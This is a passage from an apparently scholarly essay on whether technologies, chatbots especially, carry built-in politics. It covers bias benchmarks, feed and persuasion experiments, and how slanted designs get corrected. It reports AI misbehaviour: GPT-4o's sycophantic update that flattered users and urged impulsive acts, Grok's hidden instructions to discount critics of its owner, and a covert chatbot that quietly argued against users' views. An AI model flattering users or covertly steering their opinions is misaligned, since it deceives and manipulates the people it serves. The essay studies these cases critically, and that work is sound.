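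Zajko argues that commercial aims matter most in shaping chatbots' politics. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist text, and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda was shut down after a scandal in 2021. Later developers trained their chatbots to reject open racism and sexism, mainly, in Zajko's view, to protect their products. He notes that ChatGPT will argue for either capitalism or socialism, so a company can pursue profit without making its chatbot praise markets. Chatbots promote a liberal kind of equality, which means equal treatment for individuals and certain groups but not opposition to whole systems of domination.

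Both explanations start from business interests, but they lead to different predictions where customers disagree with capitalists. Suppose most people in one country want higher taxes on large companies and most people in another do not. If a company mainly wants to please customers and avoid scandal, its chatbot should be more sympathetic to the tax in the country that favours it. If the company is defending capitalists as a class, its chatbot should be equally unsympathetic in both. Researchers would have to control for the language of the training text, perhaps by comparing two countries that share a language. Internal documents explaining why a company changed its rules would be better evidence.

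The evidence so far tends to support commercial caution as an explanation for models' political slant. Buyl and colleagues found that, among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's was relatively favourable to China and Russia and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe. They suggest that Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one. But a smaller version of Alibaba's model, Qwen 2.5, favoured China by 18 to 1 in Bladon and Bent's English test, which seems at odds with trying to attract foreign customers. The two tests differ so much that both results could be right.

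Political pressure can also become a commercial motive, because the federal government is a valuable customer. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Google withdrew Gemini's pictures of people after a public outcry, and xAI changed Grok, which likewise suggests that companies respond to complaints. The people who write the models' rules may still be acting on sincere beliefs.

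### What companies promise and how they score

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their chatbots should not push political opinions on users, and each has published a way of measuring this.

Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help for opposing political sides, such as an essay defending Democratic health policy and another defending Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

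| Model | Even-handed | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because Claude had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness and GPT-5 had none, and Anthropic says that such prompts can noticeably change the score. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human judges in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. But the two models could also agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that did not do what the user had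 asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 looked for five faults in the answers:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
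- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case political bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to one in a hundred of those. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, that could still be a great many answers.

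Both companies have since replaced the models that were scored. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, the public document setting out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that an earlier version told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be objective by default. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and judged them "philosophically and practically similar" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

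The Spec also contains promises about OpenAI's own conduct. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it will never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity, and that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, the motive Zajko suspects. The promise about system messages does not bind other companies that build products on OpenAI's models. Anthropic likewise lets outside developers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. An app's slant may therefore come from a company the user has never heard of.

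OpenAI removed a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American economy, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. A spokesperson said that the company was streamlining the paper and that the Model Spec still stressed objectivity.

### Whether any neutral point exists

People who ask for a neutral model may want different things. Some want a model whose opinions match the middle of public opinion, but that middle varies by country. An answer about public health insurance that seemed moderate in the United States could seem right-wing in Britain. The middle may also be wrong on factual questions. Others want a model that stays silent on politics, but silence can benefit the government in power, as with the refused protest flyers.

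Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral point exists, because each culture has its own idea of neutrality. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants rival opinions to compete openly. They would rather have many different models and open information about their design than a legal duty to be neutral, which a government could abuse. Ceron and colleagues similarly argue that giving every opinion an equal chance would mean making room for defences of Nazism. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is inevitable in any model of the current design.

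Some models can be fairer than others. A company can notice that its model writes better essays for one party than for the other without knowing where the political centre is. Equal treatment is a workable standard, and outsiders can check whether a model meets it because Anthropic has published its test. Having a variety of models with different political slants helps only people who consult more than one.

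But someone still has to decide which opinions to pair. Anthropic's test mostly covers current American politics, and comparing Democratic and Republican positions cannot reveal an assumption that both parties share. If Kronlund-Drouault is right about a dominant ideology, a model could score 100 per cent on such a test and still reflect that ideology.

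## Whether built-in politics changes what people do and believe

Many AI models lean politically, but the argument also requires, as its fourth premise, that slanted designs change what people do or believe. A design can do this by restraint, selection or persuasion. Restraint makes an act impossible, expensive or dangerous, as a low bridge does for the driver of a tall bus. Selection determines which posts, articles or search results people see, and persuasion presents them with arguments. Restraint works whatever people think, while selection and persuasion depend on what they notice and accept, so evidence that one of the three works is weak evidence that the others do.

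### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on restraint comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), who studied in *AI-tocracy* whether police use of facial recognition reduces unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative areas below the provinces. They measured unrest with a database built from news articles, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government purchasing records and found 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract from 2018 called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

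Simply comparing prefectures that have more facial recognition with those that have less would be misleading, because police buy it in response to unrest. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest increased. A prefecture with a lot of facial recognition may therefore have many protests that the technology did not cause.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather and which police cannot control. They ran a statistical procedure on 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, to find combinations that predicted where unrest would break out on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then compared how much unrest such weather produced in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition and in those whose police had bought little. They adjusted for permanent differences between prefectures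 and for changes that affected the whole country.

Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police had bought more facial recognition technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases reduced this effect by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about half. When the researchers counted facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because people still had to identify the faces.

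Adjusting for local income, government revenue or police recruitment barely changed the result, and similar systems bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. These checks make it less likely that the result is a coincidence, arising only because the prefectures that bought the technology were richer or better governed. They don't exclude coincidence, because nobody assigned the technology at random. A police force that buys facial recognition after a protest may also recruit informers, or get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make unrest seem to fall. Censorship is probably not the whole explanation, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are to the authorities.

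When the weather was average, prefectures had about the same amount of unrest whether or not their police had much facial recognition. The technology may prevent only surges. Or it may reduce unrest generally, but police bought most of it where they expected trouble, which would hide the reduction. The researchers do not believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The study is about conduct, which may not reflect what people believe. People who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may dislike the government more than before. The study also compares different amounts of a technology rather than different designs. A researcher could test the effect of design by comparing systems that store every face with systems that immediately delete the faces of people the police are not looking for.

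### Feeds that choose what people see

Social media companies select and order posts with a feed algorithm, which usually favours posts that a user seems likely to react to. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers can switch people between the two at random, which keeps the users the same and changes only the design.

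In the largest early test of feed algorithms, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the results in 2023. For three months, some users had a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

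Putting posts in chronological order, though, moves all posts, whether or not they are political. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered only certain political posts on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to an AI model, which checked posts for eight signs of hostility to political opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for one group, while another group saw more such posts than usual. The study included 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024, and the changes lasted a week.

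Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between America's parties, which makes a small effect sound large. The margin of error for the warmer group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and participants answered the survey the day after the experiment ended. Still, the changes to their feeds lasted only a week. About three-quarters of the participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so people can respond to a change in which posts they see without noticing it.

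In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

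| Change in the share of users, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the "switched off" column is small enough to be due to chance, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations, and some people newly exposed to it started following conservative activists. Those who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so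 they still saw posts from many of them.

If this is right, the Meta experiment may have found no effect because it removed the algorithm only after the algorithm had helped to shape people's lists of friends and accounts. But the two groups on X had originally chosen different feeds, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may also react differently to political posts. The researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits and got similar results, but they could not match the groups on personality.

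In the experiment, switching the algorithm on did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other one, and the shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The results also do not prove that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this outcome. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, when Twitter had other owners.

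### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

Governments use selection too. China blocks many foreign news sites, and students can get round the block with special software. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied what happens when students can get past the block. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford University, they divided 1,400 university students in Beijing at random between 2015 and 2017, giving some uncensored access and leaving the others with the ordinary censored internet.

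Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information, so the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news. According to notes on the paper by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, for four months these students could earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, they still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the main foreign news sites than students given only access. By the end, 23 per cent of the newly connected students were paying for access themselves.

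A few minutes a week had a surprisingly broad effect. According to Lantern, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, these students also became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China. They passed on a little of what they learned to other students.

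The government's block therefore works partly because most people do not try to get past it. Chen and Yang calculate that the system could survive even if a large number of citizens gained uncensored access. But a few months of small payments raised the students' demand for uncensored information. Whether payments would have the same effect on older or less educated people is uncertain.

### Machines that argue

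A language model can persuade people almost without their noticing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested the next few words and was set to favour one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to write in support of its side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it. This is worrying because the assistant never argued with anyone. But the survey came straight after the writing, and many people had probably not thought much about the question before.

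A much longer experiment found that covert persuasion had very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in ordinary life. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, but one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

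Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. This makes the test realistic, since in everyday use people choose what to talk about and can leave a chatbot that keeps returning to politics. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that make participants sit through an argument probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

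*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to testing the slants that researchers have measured in existing models. It reports that talking to a model made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to side with its position, but the clear effect came from models that the researchers had told to argue for a side. When the models showed only their ordinary slant, the researchers found no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter. So a chatbot can lean measurably to the left without changing its users' views, at least over a conversation or so.

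Current models are very good at persuading people, though, when told to do it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' opinions on British policies in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model by 21.

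Hackenburg and colleagues also changed the model's design so that it wrote messages as short as the debaters' and waited as long before sending them. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness came from how much it said. Participants could barely tell when a persuader said something false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more or less persuasive in several ways without changing its opinions, such as by limiting the length of its answers.

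Persuasion may weaken, though not disappear, once people suspect a bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party. The message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and the people who read it argued back more.

There is less evidence that this happens outside experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that nobody has found comparable effects in real politics. A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot for a quarter of an hour, and most don't want to. Simon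 (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that models' persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. However, a successful covert operation would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that there are none.

### Which effects last

These studies measure such different things that it is impossible to rank the three mechanisms by size. No common scale relates a quarter less unrest after certain weather to two degrees of warmth towards the other party. It is easier to compare how long the effects last.

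The effects of persuasion fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, people who had talked to the AI model were no more generous than others when they had another chance to give about four and a half months later.

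Selection can have longer-lasting effects because it can keep supplying new material. Someone who follows an activist after seeing one post may read that activist every day for years. The Beijing students kept reading foreign news after the payments ended, and their opinions stayed changed. In both cases people gain a habit or a source, which a single conversation with a chatbot does not usually give them.

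Technology can restrain people without changing their beliefs, so the restraint lasts as long as the equipment works and somebody is willing to use it. Government purchases can also fund improvements to the equipment. After winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, Chinese facial-recognition companies produced about ten more software products over the next two years than would otherwise be expected, and many had commercial uses. But if the cameras failed or the police stopped acting on the footage, people who had only been afraid could protest again, with their opinions unchanged.

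This difference matters to a government choosing a method. Restraint can make people obey while they remain hostile, whereas selection and persuasion can win agreement that would last without police. But agreement and action are only loosely linked. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both political attitudes and behaviour, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects can be uncorrelated. A chatbot that changes people's survey answers may therefore not get them to sign a petition.

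### Whether small effects add up

Small effects can have large consequences. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million users would be a million people, and about 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin decided the 2020 American presidential election.

However, effects on individual users add up across a population only if they shift opinion in the same direction. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against whatever each user already believed, so many of its effects would cancel out. A company that wanted to move a country towards one policy would spend much of its effort on people who already supported that policy. Rival chatbots with different slants could also offset one another, although most models tested so far lean the same way on many questions. Changing someone's mind about one economic policy also rarely changes that person's vote.

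Whether effects accumulate over the years depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each eight-week period adds one point and a fraction *r* of the existing shift survives to the next period. The total then approaches 1/(1 − *r*) points. If 30 per cent survives, the total levels off at about 1.4 points however long people use the chatbot. If 80 per cent survives, it levels off at five. If nothing fades, it grows by about 6.5 points a year.

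The persuasion experiments suggest that the lower figures are more realistic, since more than half of the effect usually disappeared within a month. But those participants had only one conversation with the persuader, and regular reminders might slow the fading. People may also get bored with a repeated argument, so that each period adds less than the last. Nobody has yet tested this in a covert experiment lasting several years.

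Selection may accumulate more easily. After people on X began to follow conservative activists, even their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. If those posts lead people to more conservative accounts, the effect could grow without further changes to the algorithm. This is a reasonable prediction, but the X experiment lasted only seven weeks, which was too short to establish it.

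### What a short experiment can miss

Critics of technology often worry more about a slower change than about persuasion. They fear that people will stop noticing there is anything to argue about, as Winner thought had happened with cars and telephones. Most of these experiments could not detect such a change.

One reason is that everyone in an experiment has already lived with the technology. Both groups in the Meta study had used algorithmic feeds for years, and three months with a differently ordered feed could not undo that exposure. Stopping using a platform altogether is a stronger change. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised, although removing only its algorithm two years later had no detectable effect.

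Experiments also change the technology for only a few people and leave the society around them as it was. A woman whose feed becomes calmer for a week still has angry relatives, and politicians still write for the old algorithm. If everybody's feed changed, relatives and politicians might change too, and the effect could be much larger than in the experiment. It could also be smaller, if activists learned to write posts that the new algorithm promoted.

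Another difficulty is that researchers' questionnaires usually cover matters people already dispute. Opinions on these can change within weeks, while party loyalty hardly changed in the X experiment. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change. An assumption that nobody questions is even harder to measure, since researchers may not think to ask about it.

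The Beijing experiment shows how easily such an effect can be missed. If the researchers had only removed the block, they would have found that students ignored foreign news and might have concluded that censorship made no difference to them. The payments revealed that the students had little idea what they were missing, and years of censorship may well have been the reason.

Critics still cannot assume that large, slow effects exist. A claim that no experiment could contradict would be worthless as evidence, and opinions change over decades for many reasons besides technology. But researchers can study slow influences when a country introduces something at different times in different places. Davide Cantoni and colleagues did this with Chinese school textbooks, which the government rewrote partly to change pupils' politics. Provinces adopted the new books in different years between 2004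 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age had used different versions for three years of school. In a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had used the new books trusted the government more and were more sceptical of free markets. Researchers could study an AI tutor's influence in the same way if schools adopted it province by province. They would need to survey pupils years later and ask about the assumptions in its lessons as well as the explicit arguments.

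## Whether feedback from use corrects a slanted design

A slanted design may change what people do or believe and still not last, because its makers can discover the slant and remove it. People who doubt the fifth premise of the argument for built-in politics expect this to happen. They say nobody can foresee everything a new technology will do, so it makes sense to release it, watch what happens, listen to complaints and revise it. The designer's politics would then matter little in the long run, because the people harmed by the design would object and the next version would be better.

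The philosopher Karl Popper defended this method for social reform in the 1940s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that nobody can predict the course of a society, because new knowledge changes how people act and nobody can know today what people will discover later. He therefore recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what was expected, and adjusts. Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society to a plan. He thought that when people failed to behave as the plan required, utopian planners would try to mould them to fit it. Critics of built-in politics fear something close to this moulding, which Popper expected to fail.

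AI companies make a similar argument. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a policy of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases gradually more capable systems and learns from how people use them, rather than assuming it can predict every problem from theory. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access.

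That example fits Popper's method well, but a public release fits less well. He warned against reforms so complex that the reformer cannot "disentangle causes and effects" (quoted by Econlib, an economics website). A new version of a popular chatbot may combine dozens of changes and reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also objected to the company's statement. He thinks it tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Political slants rarely produce such evidence, so under that rule the company would nearly always learn about them after release.

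### Why designs become hard to change

Winner thought that correction would usually come too late, because a technology's original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes" after the first commitments. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made a related argument in *The Social Control of Technology*, published the same year as Winner's essay. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know about the harm, and they must still be able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).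 By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but by then drivers, oil companies and whole suburbs depended on cars as they were. Technologies become entrenched partly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Entrenchment is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups form around a technology they have an interest in keeping, and obstruct attempts to control it.

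Collingridge supported trial and error, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to distrust it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace his ideas to Popper and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small policy changes negotiated among the people they affect. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and repair, and keeping alternatives available. He distrusted projects that were slow to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. An urban highway has all four features. The data centres and pretraining behind a chatbot have most of them, but a company's written instructions to the chatbot have none.

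Croy objects that this advice is hard to follow without the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. If smog was unforeseeable in 1908, nobody could have known how much to spend on monitoring the air. Croy thinks that with most technologies, developers are between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that they should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

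Political slants are often easier to foresee than smog. Predicting smog required a theory of atmospheric chemistry, but a planner in 1925 could have asked how families without cars would reach a beach. When the people a design will exclude can be asked beforehand, ignorance is a weak excuse for not anticipating the effect. The dilemma is more serious for slow changes in how people think, which neither the designer nor the people affected may recognise for years.

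### Four steps from harm to repair

Feedback corrects a slanted design only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the design, people with influence over the designer then complain, and the repair is cheap enough for the designer to make.

In an invented example, a town builds a bridge too low for the bus to the hospital. Elsewhere, a company gives its chatbot a hidden instruction to emphasise the drawbacks of trade unions whenever users ask about them. The percentages below are also invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

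| Step | Low bridge | Chatbot instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Passengers notice on the first day (100%) | Each user sees one plausible answer (20%) |
| Somebody finds the cause | A tape measure settles it (100%) | Outsiders cannot see the instruction and may blame the training text (30%) |
| Influential people complain | Bus passengers have few friends on the council (50%) | Unions can get the attention of some newspapers (50%) |
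| The repair is cheap enough | The town must rebuild the bridge or dig out the road (10%) | An engineer deletes a sentence (95%) |
| **All four succeed** | **5%** | **About 3%** |

With these numbers, the chatbot's slant is slightly more likely to survive than the bridge's, although removing it costs almost nothing. Making the repair free would hardly help. If the company had to publish its instructions, however, anyone who suspected a slant could find the cause, and the chance of correction would rise to nearly 10 per cent. More people would probably notice the slant too. The real figures are unknown, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps shows why a slant can go uncorrected even when the software is easy to edit.

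### Six attempts at correction

Six cases, two involving concrete and steel and four involving AI, show where correction succeeds and where it stalls.

| Design | Who complained | How long the fix took | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| City buses with steps | Disabled passengers | 20 years to get a strong law, then nearly 20 to replace the buses | Yes |
| Urban highways | Residents, many of them Black or poor | Decades, where it has happened at all | Partly |
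| Gemini's pictures of people | Users, commentators and the press | Days to switch off, six months to replace | Apparently |
| Grok's instructions | Users and journalists | About a day each time | Each fix held, but new faults followed |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Users | Four days | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1's censorship | Users and companies abroad | Four weeks | Only in the retrained copy, and not in every version of it |

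Disabled Americans knew from experience that steps kept wheelchairs off buses, but they lacked the influence to change the design. In 1970 Congress declared that disabled people had the same right as others to use public transport, but it did little to enforce this. When the government later required lifts on new buses, transit agencies challenged the rule, and in 1981 a court struck it down. By then activists had begun to block buses in Denver. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 finally required agencies to buy only accessible buses. About a third of the country's city buses had a lift or ramp at the time, and nearly all had one by the late 2000s.

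Agencies could make this change fairly cheaply because they replace a bus after about 12 years anyway, but they do not replace underground stations. Congress required agencies to adapt only the most important existing stations, and in 2022 New York's transport authority promised to make 95 per cent of its subway stations accessible by 2055. The same group made the same complaint about buses and stations. Stations have changed more slowly mostly because they last longer and cost more to rebuild, as Collingridge would have predicted.

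Highways through American cities show how designers can exploit residents' lack of influence from the start. Ein Habar writes that planners sent these roads along "the path of political least resistance", through districts where most residents were Black and had low incomes. The roads displaced about a million people. Residents quickly saw the harm and its cause, but planners had chosen the routes partly because residents' complaints would not stop them. Better-connected districts did stop some roads. In 1959, San Francisco's elected supervisors cancelled several planned freeways after protests.

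Removing a finished highway is much harder. In 1986, San Francisco's voters rejected a proposal to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, which cut the city off from its waterfront. An earthquake damaged it in 1989, and the city pulled it down two years later. After the earthquake, the city had to pay to either repair or demolish the road, whereas in 1986 it could have kept it at no cost. Congress created a programme in 2021 to help cities remove or bridge over such roads.

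Demolishing a road does not necessarily undo the harm it caused. In New Haven, Connecticut, a removal project focused on attracting businesses, and Ein Habar reports that its main result was more commuters' cars in the city. He also warns that removal can push up rents and displace the same communities again. Some effects of the original design remain in where people live and how they get to work. Evidence from use can also mislead reformers, because free roads encourage driving, and planners can then cite the traffic as proof that the city needs the road. Collingridge described a similar circle in energy planning, where companies built power stations to meet forecast demand and customers then used the extra power.

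#### Google and xAI

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian people as German soldiers in the Second World War. Elon Musk and many conservative commentators joined the complaints, and within days Google stopped Gemini from producing any pictures of people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. An article that Zajko cites reported on 28 August that users would be able to create pictures of people again, and no comparable outcry followed.

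This was an easy case for feedback because anyone could see the fault in a single picture, everyone agreed about what German soldiers looked like in 1943, and the people complaining had large audiences. Google could also switch off one feature while keeping the rest. A slant in how a chatbot summarises tax policy has none of these advantages except perhaps the last.

xAI has corrected its chatbot Grok even faster, but it has had to do so repeatedly. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed employees for making both changes without approval and reversed them within about a day, and after the second it began to publish Grok's instructions. In early July it added an instruction not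 to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler in public replies on X. xAI deleted the posts and removed the instruction, and later blamed a code change that had led Grok to echo extreme posts by users.

All of these repairs held, but they were easy to make because instructions are easy to change, which also makes it easy to introduce the next slant. Complaints from outsiders got xAI to remove the outputs that caused scandals, but did not reverse the broader direction of the changes. In June, Musk, xAI's owner, had complained that Grok was repeating the views of established news organisations, and promised to fix it. When the *New York Times* compared versions of Grok that summer, it found that by mid-July the answers had moved to the right, as Musk had wanted, on more than half of its test questions, especially those about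 government and the economy.

#### OpenAI and the flattering model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a correction in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too much. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

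OpenAI could have acted before the release, when some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But it had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It released the update because of those users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

Finding the cause was also hard. OpenAI had tested several changes separately and then combined them, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that an OpenAI model designer had blamed a system message for unintended effects at launch. Both explanations may be partly right. Outsiders will find it much harder to identify which change made a model favour a political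 party, since even people with full access to a model struggle to say which change made it flatter users.

The fix removed the worst behaviour, but GPT-4o kept its reputation for sycophancy. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* still called it "notoriously sycophantic" in February 2026. The Decoder reports that a support group had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Most people were using GPT-4o, so the count does not show how much its design contributed.

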